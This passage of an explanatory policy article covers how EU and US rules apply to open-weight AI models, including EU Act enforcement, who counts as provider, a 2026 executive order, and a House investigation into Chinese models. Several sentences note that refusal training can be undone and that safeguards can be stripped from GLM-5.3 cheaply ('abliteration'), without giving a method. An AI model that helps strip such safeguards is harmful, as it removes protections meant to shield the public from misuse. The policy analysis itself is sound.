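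Some of the measures available to these providers don't suit open weights. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists filtering, continuous monitoring, refusal training and phased access among the ways to keep risk acceptable. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Providers can't monitor a model after users download it, and users can undo refusal training, so controlling the risk of an open release depends more on filtering the training data and on deciding whether to publish.

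Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to recall it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall could stop official distribution in the EU but could not retrieve existing copies, so the threat of a fine matters more before release than after.

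Hosts and services fall under other rules. If a developer uploads its model to a repository, the Commission treats the developer, not the repository, as the provider. A company that builds an edited model into a product may become responsible for that product as an AI system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, explains that someone whose modification results in a "high-risk" system may become its new provider. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, such as screening job applicants. A chatbot that answers everything has no obvious purpose, and CERRE notes that the purpose of a general-purpose system can be difficult to determine.

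### The position in the United States

The US federal government has relied on voluntary measures. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for early government access to the most advanced models. A developer that takes part might learn that its open model is dangerous before publishing it, but would still decide whether to publish. Politico reported in April that Congress had moved slowly on AI regulation while states passed their own laws, and that Trump wanted Congress to override those laws.

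The lawmakers who watched the demonstration have continued to follow the subject, and NCITE (2026) returned to Capitol Hill in September to give a second demonstration. But the House Homeland Security Committee's main work on open models has concerned China. Late in 2026, it and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees acknowledge that someone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars. Their recommendations come under headings about building an American alternative, finding out which models companies are running, sharing information about threats, penalising the illicit copying of American models, and setting durable rules with allies.

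An American alternative could reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers and the risk of hidden behaviour in their models. It wouldn't reduce the risk from abliteration, because people can edit American open models in the same way. At the June hearing, Ogles warned of foreign adversaries who copy American models and release them without safeguards. In the same speech, he called for capable American open-weight models that developers can adapt. If those models are good enough to compete with GLM-5.3, their developers will have to decide whether they would still publish the models if they had no refusals.
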